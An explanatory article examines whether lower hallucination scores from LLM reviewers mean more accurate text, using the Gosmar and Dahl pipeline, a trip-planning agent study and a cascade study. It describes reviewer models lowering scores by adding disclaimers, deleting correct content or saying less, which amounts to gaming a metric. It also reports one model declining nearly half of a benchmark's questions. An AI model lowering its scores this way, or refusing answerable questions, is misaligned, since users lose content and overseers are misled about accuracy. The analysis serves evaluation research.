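# Does a lower hallucination score from LLM reviewers mean more accurate text?

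## Hallucination scores, factual accuracy and LLM reviewers

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text in which some statements are false or invented, a problem researchers call hallucination. Checking the text by hand takes time and money, so some developers use language models for this too. One model writes the text, others review and rewrite it, and another scores each version for how much hallucination it contains. If the score falls, the developers may report that the text has become more accurate. Whether they are right depends on what the score measures and how well the models can check facts.

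Suppose a small museum wants a web page about Ada Renn, an imaginary Victorian bridge engineer. One language model drafts the page, a second reviews and rewrites the draft, and a third reviews and rewrites the second's version. A fourth model then scores all three versions for hallucination from 0 to 100. The draft gets 60, the first revision 35 and the final text 15, and the museum announces that its review process has removed three quarters of the errors. Nobody at the museum has checked the text against any source, and the models had none to consult. Real pipelines work this way, and *Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) reports a falling score for one of them.

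Each version of the text in such a pipeline is called a stage. An LLM reviewer is a language model that checks, rewrites or scores its own or another model's text. The number it assigns is a hallucination score, and a lower score should mean less false or invented content.

### Two meanings of hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which a model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might disagree because it is true.

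The older meaning of "hallucination" is tied to a source text. According to Liu and colleagues, the word first described machine translations unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the original document did not support, even if that part was correct. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, many authors extended the word to fluent text that is factually wrong.

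Both meanings often apply at once. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it. The summary contradicts the article and is also false. But either meaning can apply without the other, as two examples from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) show. In one, the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they were held. A model that answers "Paris" gives the true location but contradicts the document. In the other, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games. That answer was false by December 2024, although it was consistent with the model's training data.

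Bang and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for text that is inconsistent with the user's input or the training data, so they would not apply it to the Tokyo answer. They use "factuality" for correctness about the world, which can only be established with an authority outside the model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats both as kinds of hallucination, which it calls "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". Liu and colleagues propose a single definition in which the evaluator first states what counts as the truth (a document, a database, the real world) and which source takes precedence if two conflict. A text contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

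The choice of term matters less than stating what the text was compared with. Readers need that information to interpret a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", as Liu and colleagues put it. The museum supplied no document, so its text cannot be unfaithful to one. Visitors want to know whether Renn was born in 1831, so accuracy for the museum's text has to mean truth about the world.

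### Claims and what to count

A page of text is rarely true or false as a whole, so evaluators break it into claims. A claim is a single statement that someone can check on its own. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) adds that evidence must be able to show objectively whether it is true or false. The sentence "Ada Renn, born in Leith in 1831, designed the Carrow viaduct and died in 1899" contains four claims, about her birthplace, her year of birth, the viaduct and her year of death. Plenty of text contains no claims, and *TriQua* (2026) instructs a claim-extracting model to skip pure advice ("You should verify this") and signposting ("Here is the summary").

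Whole sentences are too coarse for this purpose. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), the study behind much of today's claim-by-claim scoring, found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained an average of 4.4 facts, and that 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. But there is no single correct way to split sentences into claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that two models can split the same passage into different numbers of claims and so produce different scores. If only Renn's year of birth is wrong, one claim in four is false. If the splitter also extracts "Renn designed a viaduct" as a separate claim, one in five is false for the same text.

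The true error rate is the number of false claims in a text divided by the total number of claims, regardless of what any reviewer concludes. If 12 of the museum's 60 claims are false, the true error rate is 20%. Evaluators can only estimate this rate. Min and colleagues, for instance, measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, which was 58% for ChatGPT. The other 42% is not an error rate, because some of those claims were irrelevant to the person in question and others may be true but missing from Wikipedia. In biographies from the search-based system PerplexityAI, annotators marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul* as unsupported, although it appears on Wikipedia's page for *Românul* instead of the page for Arbore. Some schemes therefore have a separate label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

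A low error rate is easier to value when one knows how much the text covers. Coverage is the number of correct claims a text makes out of those the question calls for. If a decent short biography of Renn needs 20 facts and the page gets 15 of them right, its coverage is 75%. (Writers on claim extraction also use the word for how completely a splitter captures the claims in a passage, which is a different matter.)

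Someone has to decide which facts belong on the list. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build theirs from documents retrieved for the question. A language model extracts short facts from the documents and rates each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. The researchers rank the facts by a weighted sum of the two ratings and keep the top of the ranking. Their measure, which they call factual recall, is then

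recall = reference facts that the text covers ÷ all reference facts on the list.

They also compute a version that gives important facts more weight, so leaving out the viaduct lowers the score of Renn's biography more than leaving out the name of her dog. Both versions depend on the quality of the list of reference facts, and *VeriFact* (2025) acknowledges that its own list may omit relevant facts.

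Error rate and coverage are separate measurements, and some developers publish something close to both. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. It also reports the number of correct claims per response, which was 7.2 for gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3. This count doesn't fully measure coverage, because it doesn't show how many claims the question called for, but it does show whether the lower error rate came with much shorter answers.

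To learn a text's true error rate, someone has to check its claims against evidence. A gold label is a person's verdict on a claim after such a check, which an evaluation treats as the truth. In Min and colleagues' study, freelancers first corrected a model's split of each biography into individual facts. Other freelancers then marked each relevant fact as supported or not supported by English Wikipedia. The work cost about $4 per biography, so labeling thousands of texts would be expensive. The museum has no gold labels, but it could get some by sending a volunteer to the archive to check the list of claims.

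### How an LLM reviewer produces a score

Most of the literature calls a model in this role a judge. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain that the evaluator combines the text under review with a prompt, and the model generates an evaluation as a continuation of the two. The score is therefore also generated text, produced by the same process as the draft. How useful it is to a reader depends largely on the form the prompt specifies.

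An overall rating is the simplest form. The prompt names some criteria and a scale, commonly 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, and the model replies with a number. The museum's 60, 35 and 15 are overall ratings. They don't include a list of false statements, so nobody can tell which sentences lowered the number, or whether the model would have given the same number for other reasons.

Alternatively, the reviewer can judge each claim separately with a yes or no. Gu and colleagues reproduce a prompt that asks whether an article supports a given sentence. The hallucination score is then the share of claims that the reviewer flags. This takes more model calls, but it leaves a record that a person can check line by line, and the score has the same unit as the true error rate.

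LLM reviewers also differ in whose text they read. In self-review, which Gu and colleagues describe, a model criticizes its own output and revises it after a verdict like "Modification needed". In the museum's pipeline, a different model does each job. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) surveys arrangements with one reviewer and with several, and lists three things a reviewer can return: a result, an explanation of it, and feedback for improving the text. A pipeline that acts on the feedback and reports the result uses its reviewers both to improve the text and to grade it.

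An LLM can review its own text or another model's, with or without a reference. With a reference, it compares the text with a correct answer or a source document. In reference-free judging it has neither, and must rely on what it learned in training and on how the text reads. Li and colleagues use "reference-free" a little more loosely, to include checking a text against its source context, but they identify the method as weak on subjects the model lacks knowledge about. The museum's fourth model is judging without a reference, on a subject where the best evidence may be in a box in the archive.

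### Sensitivity and specificity

A reviewer that gives a verdict on each claim can miss a false claim or flag a true one. Its sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims that it leaves unflagged. Measuring either rate requires gold labels that identify which claims are false.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical judge that accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. Applied to claims, those rates give a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Here is how that reviewer would do, on average, with 100 claims of which 20 are false:

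| | Reviewer flags the claim | Reviewer leaves it unflagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False claims | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| True claims | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The sensitivity is 14 out of 20 and the specificity 72 out of 80. The hallucination score is 22%, pleasingly close to the true error rate of 20%. But the reviewer has got 14 of the 100 claims wrong, and the score looks good only because the 8 false alarms roughly make up for the 6 misses. In general,

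expected score = (true error rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true error rate) × (1 − specificity).

With the numbers from the table, that is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.22. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same relation for the share of responses that a judge marks correct. Only a perfect reviewer gives the right figure at every error rate. Lee and colleagues describe the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything, which would give any text a hallucination score of zero.

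The meanings of sensitivity and specificity are swapped in these two papers, where a correct response is the "positive" case. Sensitivity there is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects.

### The inference and its four premises

The museum took its scores at face value, as others do. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections, such as averaging over several prompts, without modelling how often the judge is wrong.

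For "the text is more accurate" to be worth announcing, it should mean that the true error rate has gone down and that coverage has not gone down with it. A text with one correct sentence left in it has no errors, but nobody would call it a better biography. To get from "the score fell" to accuracy in this sense, one needs four premises:

1. The score counts false statements. What moves it is the number of claims that are false about the world, and not the tone of the text, its hedging or some other feature.
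2. The fall was not obtained by leaving out correct content. The final text still makes the correct claims that the question calls for, at least as many of them as the draft did.
3. The reviewer can tell true from false. At a minimum, it flags a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones, as the reviewer in the table does with 70% against 10%.
4. The reviewer does this equally well before and after revision. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same for the polished final text as for the rough draft, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the claims.

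## What the score counts: disclaimers or false statements

Gosmar and Dahl (January 2025, revised November 2026) published their pipeline's scoring formula, the instructions to each model and the average change in each part of the score, so readers can check the first premise, that the score counts false statements, for this pipeline. The score fell on almost every prompt because of added disclaimers, while the amount of content presented as fact hardly changed.

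### The pipeline and its formula

Gosmar and Dahl used a language model to generate 310 prompts about things that don't exist, mixed with enough real geography and history to sound plausible. One is about the telepathic messages of the Kingdom of Uloria, and another is about the cuisine of a civilization beneath Mount Kilimanjaro. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, answered each prompt under an instruction never to add a disclaimer. Two reviewers, both using the stronger GPT-4o, then rewrote the answer in turn. They were instructed to make it clear and factual and to add explicit disclaimers to speculative or fictional content, "even if it is a repetition". The first reviewer also sent the second a short note on what seemed invented.

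An evaluator, also built on GPT-4o, read the draft and both revisions and gave each text four numbers:

- Claim density (in the paper, Factual Claim Density) is the number of claims per 100 words that appear to be historical, scientific or otherwise verifiable.
- Evidence references (Factual Grounding References) are the number of times the text appeals to real-world evidence, such as "historical records" or "archaeological findings".
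- Disclaimers (Fictional Disclaimer Frequency) are the number of expressions per 100 words that mark the text as fictional, such as "myth" or "imagined".
- Contextualization (Explicit Contextualization Score) is the number of statements per 100 words that place the content outside reality, such as "purely fictional" or "no real-world basis".

Disclaimers and contextualization overlap, since the phrase "purely fictional" can raise both. The Total Hallucination Score adds claim density and evidence references and subtracts the other two. Gosmar and Dahl gave each indicator a weight of 0.25 and divided the result by the number of agents, which was three:

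score = 0.25 × (claim density + evidence references − disclaimers − contextualization) ÷ 3.

This is the sum in the brackets divided by 12. Lower is better, and a score can be negative.

Calculating these numbers doesn't require knowing whether any claim is true, so a true claim raises claim density as much as a false one. This matters little for the 310 prompts, because almost any factual-looking claim about an invented kingdom is false, and Gosmar and Dahl say they designed the indicators for this scenario. It would matter a great deal on the museum's page about Ada Renn, where an accurate sentence about her birthplace and her viaduct would worsen the score, and a reference to the parish register would worsen it further.

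The evaluator's numbers can't be literal counts either. It gave a draft of about 200 words, about a Library of Avencord, a claim density of 0.2 per 100 words, which would mean the whole draft contains 0.4 claims. The instruction quoted in the paper names the four indicators without defining them, so the evaluator may have returned general impressions. The instruction also lists the agents by name, so the evaluator could distinguish the draft from the text that had been reviewed twice.

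### The Library of Avencord

The prompt for that draft asked about the architecture and scholarly contributions of a lost library that supposedly held the writings of extraterrestrial visitors. In GPT-3.5's answer, the library stands in a hidden valley, combines elven craftsmanship with "celestial design" and holds texts that the visitors left behind, which led researchers to discoveries that changed history. Despite the ban on disclaimers, the model repeatedly writes "said to" and mentions that many people consider the library a legend.

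The first revision opens with "Legend tells of" and calls the architecture "speculated". In its note to the next reviewer, the model writes that it has kept the original narrative while making clear that the information rests on legends and rumors. The final text adds "according to conjecture", "theoretical writings" and "alleged texts", but it keeps the valley, the elves, the extraterrestrials and the scholars with their discoveries. It also keeps the explorers who are still looking for the library, and mentions them without a hedge.

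| | Claim density | Evidence references | Disclaimers | Contextualization | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Draft | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0083 |
| First revision | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.0167 |
| Final text | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.0333 |

For the final text, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.4, which divided by 12 gives a score of −0.0333. Between the draft and the final text, claim density fell by 0.1 and evidence references rose by 0.1, so these two changes cancel out. The score's fall of 0.0417 therefore comes entirely from the extra disclaimers and contextualization.

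### Where the average fall came from

Across all 310 prompts, the average score was 0.0008 for the drafts, −0.0392 for the first revisions and −0.1305 for the final texts. The mean change from draft to final text was −0.131, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.139 to −0.124. The score fell on 302 prompts, rose on 6 and stayed the same on 2. The change was also consistent in size, with a mean drop nearly twice the standard deviation of the individual changes, so the reviewers clearly had some effect.

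The revised paper gives the average change in each indicator. Dividing by 12 shows how much each one contributed to the score:

| Indicator | Average change | Effect on the score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claim density | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| Evidence references | +0.020 | +0.002 |
| Disclaimers | +0.75 | −0.063 |
| Contextualization | +0.83 | −0.069 |
| Total | | −0.131 |

Disclaimers and contextualization account for all of the fall in the score and slightly more. The two indicators that concern factual content, claim density and evidence references, together raised the score by about 0.0004.

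The first prompt in the published results is an extreme case. According to the evaluator, the draft contained no factual-looking claims or appeals to evidence, so the reviewers had none to remove. The final text scored 1 for both disclaimers and contextualization, and its hallucination score fell from 0 to −0.1667, more than the average fall.

The instructions made this result likely. Gosmar and Dahl forbade the writer to add disclaimers, told the reviewers to add them and had the evaluator count them, so the experiment mostly shows that GPT-4o adds disclaimers on request. They didn't test a writer that was allowed to add its own. Perhaps one more line in the first prompt would have achieved as much as two rounds of review. The pattern recurs in *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026), a follow-up with human annotators, where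 contextualization accounted for 83.5% of the improvement and claim density stayed flat.

### The sign error and the percentages

These figures use the corrected formula. In the January 2025 formula, Gosmar and Dahl subtracted evidence references along with disclaimers and contextualization. A text could therefore improve its score by citing "archaeological findings" about a kingdom that never existed, although the paper defined fewer such references as better. The old formula scored the final Avencord text at (0.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.4) ÷ 12 = −0.0667, twice as far below zero as the corrected score. The revised formula adds evidence references instead, on the grounds that apparent evidence for an invented thing is worse than a bare assertion. The evaluator's numbers for each text stayed the same.

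Evidence references changed so little on average that the correction barely affects the mean fall, which was 0.135 under the old formula. The percentages in the first version were a bigger problem, with reported reductions of 826% after one review and 2,737% after two.

The Total Hallucination Score can fall by more than 100% because, unlike the number of errors on a page, it can go below zero. The drafts averaged −0.0049 under the old formula, and dividing a change of 0.1347 by 0.0049 gives about 27, or 2,700%. Under the corrected formula the drafts average 0.0008, and the same calculation would give nearly 17,000% for the same texts. If the drafts had averaged zero, the percentage would be undefined. Gosmar and Dahl dropped the percentages for this reason and now give absolute changes.

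The first version also explained a difference that existed only in the percentages. It credited the reviewers with a 700% reduction on the Library of Avencord and only 33% on a prompt about telepathic dogs that guided ships in the North Sea. It suggested that the reviewers could use real knowledge of architecture and scholarship for the library but had nothing similar to use for the dogs. In the corrected scores, both texts improve by 0.042. The draft about the dogs started lower because the evaluator had already rated it as open fantasy.

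The museum's announcement has a similar weakness. A fall from 60 to 15 is a reduction of three quarters only if zero on the scale means no errors and 30 means half as many errors as 60. A language model's overall rating may not meet these conditions.

### What better framing is worth

Gosmar and Dahl now agree that the score measures framing. In the revision, they write that the fall in the score "should be read as stronger epistemic framing", not as a proportional reduction in hallucinated content. In the January 2025 version, they had claimed that the pipeline could bring responses closer to "factual accuracy". The revised sentence refers instead to making it explicit that the content is fictional. But in the conclusion they still credit the reviewers with reducing the density of supposed factual claims, though the density changed by only 0.015.

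If accuracy matters because false beliefs are harmful, a disclaimer can still help even when it leaves every claim in place. The only correct answer to a question about the Library of Avencord is that the library does not exist, so a reader is better off with a warning than without one. Someone who reads that a story is "purely fictional" has little reason to believe the rest of it. Gosmar and Dahl argue that disclaimers keep a response from misleading the user, and they cite earlier research on how explicit markers separate satire from news and fiction from nonfiction.

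We don't know how much the disclaimers help, because Gosmar and Dahl didn't ask readers what they believed after reading the texts. The formula also counts disclaimers regardless of which statements they qualify. A disclaimer is nearly always appropriate on these prompts, but on the museum's page, where most claims are true, a reviewer could lower the score and make the page worse by writing "legend has it that Renn designed the Carrow viaduct".

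Other evaluations also mix how a claim is worded with whether it is true. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) includes a hallucination rubric for a judge that can compare the answer with a source text. Under the rubric, every fact must have direct support in that source and speculative details are not allowed, but the answer should also indicate uncertainty where information is incomplete. Although the judge is instructed to ignore style and presentation, a guess with "perhaps" in front of it violates one criterion and arguably satisfies another, and the judge has to combine both into one score.

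Framing is fairly easy to measure separately. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses simple programs to count hedges and detect disclaimers, and it treats the results as measures of hedging. One of its tests searches for disputed claims that a model states without a hedge, such as claims about seed oils or the causes of historical collapses. The benchmark compares disputed topics with settled ones because a hedge that is appropriate when explaining why a civilization collapsed would be out of place when stating the boiling point of water.

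### Whether "legend says" is an error

Anyone counting false statements in the final Avencord text has to decide whether to include "Legend speaks of the grand Library of Avencord". Published evaluations suggest different answers. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, instructs its human annotators to label a cautious answer as no hallucination and a wrong or fabricated answer given with high confidence as a hallucination. The automatic annotator in *ANAH-v2* (2024) counts a sentence as a hallucination if the evidence contradicts it or if nothing can verify it.

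There are at least two other options. An evaluator could remove "legend says" or "may" and check whatever is left. Or the evaluator could treat a report as a claim about its source, and check whether the source really says so. The four rules are then:

- Caution rule: cautious wording is never an error.
- Evidence rule: a statement is an error if evidence contradicts it or cannot confirm it.
- Content rule: the evaluator removes the hedge or the attribution and checks the rest.
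- Source rule: a report is an error if the source does not exist or does not say what the text attributes to it.

Suppose that Renn's obituary says she died in 1898, while the burial register says 1899 and is right. The rules give these verdicts:

| Sentence | Caution rule | Evidence rule | Content rule | Source rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Library of Avencord stood in a hidden valley. | Error | Error | Error | Error |
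| Legend speaks of the Library of Avencord. | Correct | Error | Error | Error |
| Renn's obituary says that she died in 1898. | Correct | Correct | Error | Correct |
| Renn may have died in 1898. | Correct | Error | Error | No verdict |

The caution rule gives the wrong result for the sentence about the legend. A language model made up the name Avencord for a test prompt, so there is no such legend, but a reader who believes the sentence will think there is. The content rule gives the wrong result for the sentence about the obituary, because the sentence accurately describes what the obituary says, and a historian may have good reason to mention it.

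The evidence rule handles both sentences well but works poorly when evidence is missing. If somebody lost the box in the archive, a true statement about Renn would count as an error. This makes the source rule the better choice for reports, provided that the evaluator separates "false" from "cannot be checked".

That leaves "Renn may have died in 1898", which cites no source. The burial register shows that she didn't die that year, but it doesn't show that the writer was wrong to be unsure. Counting the sentence as correct would be too lenient, though, because a writer could then avoid every error by adding "may" to every claim. It seems most sensible to count hedged statements separately from true and false ones.

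The final Avencord text does badly on this approach. It states that the library is the subject of legend, that people widely consider it a myth and that its contributions "are often credited with" advances in physics. These are all false claims about what people say. The reviewers have replaced false claims about a library with false claims about its reputation, so the number of errors may not have fallen. A plain statement that the library is invented would have been true. Mistakenly believing that a legend exists seems less harmful than believing in alien librarians, which is a good reason to record how serious each error is, but a less serious error still counts toward the true error rate.

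### Reports of someone else's mistake

Cautious wording lowered Gosmar and Dahl's score. Rodrigues (2026) found the opposite effect in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, which studied teams of three language-model agents that planned a trip together. A planner wrote the itinerary, a booking agent arranged flights and hotels, and an advisor covered the weather and restaurants. Rodrigues gave the booking agent a wrong destination and told it to include that destination in its updates. Some teams exchanged no messages, while in others each agent received everything the other two wrote.

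GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged each output against six facts about the trip, such as the destination, the dates and the budget. It was instructed to flag a fact if any statement in the output was incompatible with it. The hallucination score was the share of the six facts flagged, and it averaged 0.289 for teams without messages and 0.554 for teams with them. Rodrigues concluded that the wrong destination was spreading from agent to agent, and had drawn the same conclusion from earlier runs in a June 2026 preprint.

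But suppose the planner writes that the booking record lists Lisbon although the task gives Barcelona as the destination. That statement is accurate and useful to the traveler, but the judge still flags it because Lisbon is incompatible with the correct destination.

Rodrigues therefore had three models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, label the saved outputs again. They separated wrong values that an output asserted from those that it only attributed to another agent or record. An output asserted a wrong value if it stated the value as its own view or planned on it. GPT-4o mini had in effect been counting mentions, which are the two kinds added together. On the new labels, the effect of exchanging messages was

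change in mentions = change in assertions + change in attributions

0.1996 = −0.0208 + 0.2204.

The share of wrong values that the agents asserted fell slightly, but the 95% confidence interval for the change, −0.0458 to +0.0041, is compatible with no change. Rodrigues examined 50 outputs from planner and advisor agents that had received the booking agent's messages. In 49, the agent attributed the wrong destination to someone else, and in the other it gave the correct destination. Rodrigues has withdrawn the claim that the error was spreading.

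Mentions had also inflated the score for teams that exchanged no messages. GPT-4o mini flagged the length of the trip in every output from their planners, but under the new labels only 5% of those outputs asserted a wrong length. Most of the others contained a note that the partial itinerary didn't match the length the planner had been given.

An insensitive measure would also have shown no rise in assertions, so Rodrigues compared teams with planted errors to teams without them. Assertions of wrong values were 0.12 higher with the planted errors. This check is limited because 97% of the difference came from the booking agent, which was instructed to state the wrong values. The labels might still miss a planner that quietly adopted the wrong city.

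The evidence is limited in other ways too. The main comparison included only ten trials with messages, and no person has checked the labels yet. Rodrigues later ran 40 new trials per condition with two Claude models as judges. Assertions fell by 0.0505 when a wrong value counted only if both judges labeled it as asserted, and rose by 0.0161 when one judge was enough. Messages may therefore spread a few errors after all. The rise in mentions is better supported, because it appeared under both counting rules and persisted when Rodrigues removed the instructions inviting agents to report conflicts.

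A score based on mentions biases the comparison whenever one set of texts reports more mistakes than the other, and review can easily create that difference. If the museum's draft gives 1898 as the year of Renn's death, a good reviewer might write that the obituary gives 1898 but the burial register shows 1899. A judge that flags any incompatible date would flag both the draft and the correction. If the reviewer just deleted the date, the score would fall. Rodrigues makes the same point about teams of agents, where such a score favors an agent that ignores its teammates over one that points out their mistake.

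Rodrigues recommends reporting assertions as the hallucination rate, with attributions alongside. For texts about invented things, the evaluator would also have to check the source, because these labels only show whether the writer commits to a claim. Three outputs in which an agent blamed the wrong teammate for the wrong city still counted as attributions. "Legend speaks of the Library of Avencord" would get the same label, even though no such legend exists.

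## Lower error rates from saying less

Even a score that counts only false statements can fall because the text says less. The true error rate is the share of claims that are false, and a reviewer that deletes claims can change both the number of false claims and the total.

Suppose a draft of the museum's page makes 20 claims about Ada Renn, 5 of them false, and a cautious reviewer cuts it to 6 claims with 1 false. If a decent biography of her needs 20 facts, the two versions compare like this:

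| | Draft | After deletion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claims | 20 | 6 |
| False claims | 5 | 1 |
| Correct claims | 15 | 5 |
| True error rate | 25% | 17% |
| Coverage | 75% | 25% |

The error rate has fallen by a third, but the page has lost two thirds of its correct claims. The reviewer didn't need much skill to do this, because deletion lowers the error rate whenever the deleted claims have a higher error rate than the whole text. Of the 14 claims it deleted, 4 (29%) were false, compared with the 25% that random deletion would have given on average. The reviewer flagged 80% of the false claims and 67% of the true ones. The third premise, that it flags a larger share of the false claims, therefore holds, but the second, that the text keeps its correct content, fails badly.

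Asking for a shorter text can also lower the error rate, with no reviewer involved. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that evidence supported about 94.5% of the facts in 100-word biographies, 92.2% in 200-word ones and 90.5% in those of around 500 words. If the facts are equally dense at every length, the longest biographies still contain nearly five times as many correct facts as the shortest. Min and colleagues found that errors were more common among facts later in a biography, so a reviewer could probably lower the error rate by cutting the end.

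### Deleting, generalizing and declining

A reviewer that doubts whether Renn was born in 1831 can say less by deleting the date, replacing it with "in the early 1830s", or writing that her date of birth is uncertain.

Deleting a claim helps readers when it is false or so trivial that they won't miss it. But readers can't see a deletion, so they don't know to look elsewhere for what was removed. Precision doesn't reveal the gap either. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compares normal responses with responses that lack the key information and responses that get it wrong. In the wrong responses, precision starts low and rises as later correct claims offset the early errors. In the responses that lack the key information, precision stays high throughout.

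Generalizing works if the vaguer statement still answers the question. "In the early 1830s" is precise enough for most museum visitors, though not for someone tracing the family. "Renn was born in the nineteenth century" is very unlikely to be wrong about a Victorian engineer, but it tells the reader almost nothing.

Declining to answer is best when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. The reader can at least see that the answer is missing. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about people, places and other entities, recommends that a model that declines also explain where to find reliable information. The paper warns that declining too often makes a model much less useful. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, declined 49.4% of the test's questions.

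### The cascade study

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination and accuracy as text passed from one model to the next. The first model answered a prompt on one of ten topics, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each later model received the prompt and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new version. Half of the 500 runs used two models and half used three, which produced 1,250 responses.

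| | Hallucination score, first to last | Factual accuracy, first to last |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two models | 0.413 to 0.345 | 0.795 to 0.790 |
| Three models | 0.422 to 0.272 | 0.789 to 0.769 |

To compute the hallucination score, the researchers first used a language model and some fixed rules to split each response into claims. They then scored every claim in two ways. One method converts the claim and a set of reference facts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gives the claim a worse score the further it lies from the nearest fact. It adds a penalty if the claim resembles known patterns of hallucination. The other method uses an LLM judge, which reads the claim and the surrounding text and estimates the probability that the claim is correct, fabricated, contradictory and so on. Its prompt includes no reference facts. The researchers average each set of scores over the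 claims and combine them:

hallucination score = w × reference score + (1 − w) × judge score.

The weight w is higher when the claims are close to the reference facts, so a score of 0.272 doesn't mean that 27% of the claims are false. A false claim, such as "Renn was born in 1841", can also be very close to a true one, such as "Renn was born in 1831".

The paper defines factual accuracy only in words, as "agreement between generated claims and verified reference facts". It can't be one minus the hallucination score, since accuracy and the hallucination score both fell. It might be the share of claims that match the facts, or the share of facts the text covers, and only the second would measure coverage. Jamshidi and colleagues believe that the later models dropped valid details and replaced specific statements with safer, less informative ones. That is plausible, but automatic methods produced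 both figures, so the study shows only that one automatic measure improved while another got slightly worse.

The paper gives no confidence interval for the accuracy loss, so it would be unwise to rely on its exact size. The average loss was 0.008 each time one model handed over to the next, with a p-value of 0.012. For a test based on averages, that would correspond to a 95% interval from about 0.002 to 0.015, but the researchers used a test based on ranks, so the conversion is rough. The paper's only interval is for the average hallucination score of all 1,250 responses (0.354 to 0.368), and the formula for that interval treats the responses as independent, although those in one chain build on each other.

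The researchers also matched claims between one version and the next. They classed 35.2% as corrected and 19.4% as weakened, while 11.4% disappeared. Another 3.8% were "overcorrected", meaning a later model distorted or needlessly removed a correct claim. The paper doesn't report how many of the claims that disappeared were true.

The score may also fall partly because LLaMA-3-70B wrote the final text. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. Jamshidi and colleagues tried all six orders of the three models, and every final score was below 0.34, so coming later in the chain does seem to help. But the choice of final model mattered too. The two orders ending with LLaMA had the lowest hallucination scores (0.263 and 0.271) and the lowest accuracy (0.772 and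 0.769), and the two ending with GPT-5.3 had the highest of both.

Less hallucination need not cost accuracy. When the researchers gave a single model retrieved documents to work from, its hallucination score was 0.352 and its accuracy 0.815, compared with 0.417 and 0.792 without them. (Another table in the paper gives 0.333 and 0.798 with documents, which is still better on both.)

### Giving credit for correct content

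Combining precision with a length penalty can discourage short, empty texts. An evaluator who expects at least 10 claims could multiply the precision of any text with fewer claims by its number of claims divided by 10. Renn's draft would keep its 75%, while the cut version would drop from 83% to 50%. But a writer can avoid the penalty by padding the page with trivial facts.

Another measure, F1@K, asks how many correct facts the reader wants and calls that number K. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to evaluate long answers. Recall at K is the number of correct claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1, and

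F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K).

With K at 20, the draft about Renn scores 0.75 and the cut version 0.38. With K at 5, the draft scores 0.86 and the cut version 0.91, because five correct facts are now enough. The ranking therefore depends on K. Jafari and colleagues object to an earlier method that set the target at the median number of claims in several models' answers, since what models usually write is a poor guide to what a reader needs.

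A list of reference facts avoids this problem, since the text then has to contain particular facts. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, built such lists for 1,813 questions about photographs and had people verify them. An LLM judge marks each item as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. An answer that names the right genus but not the species, for instance, partly meets the item. The score is

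(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted).

The researchers calculate this separately for essential, valuable and background facts, and give the three results weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

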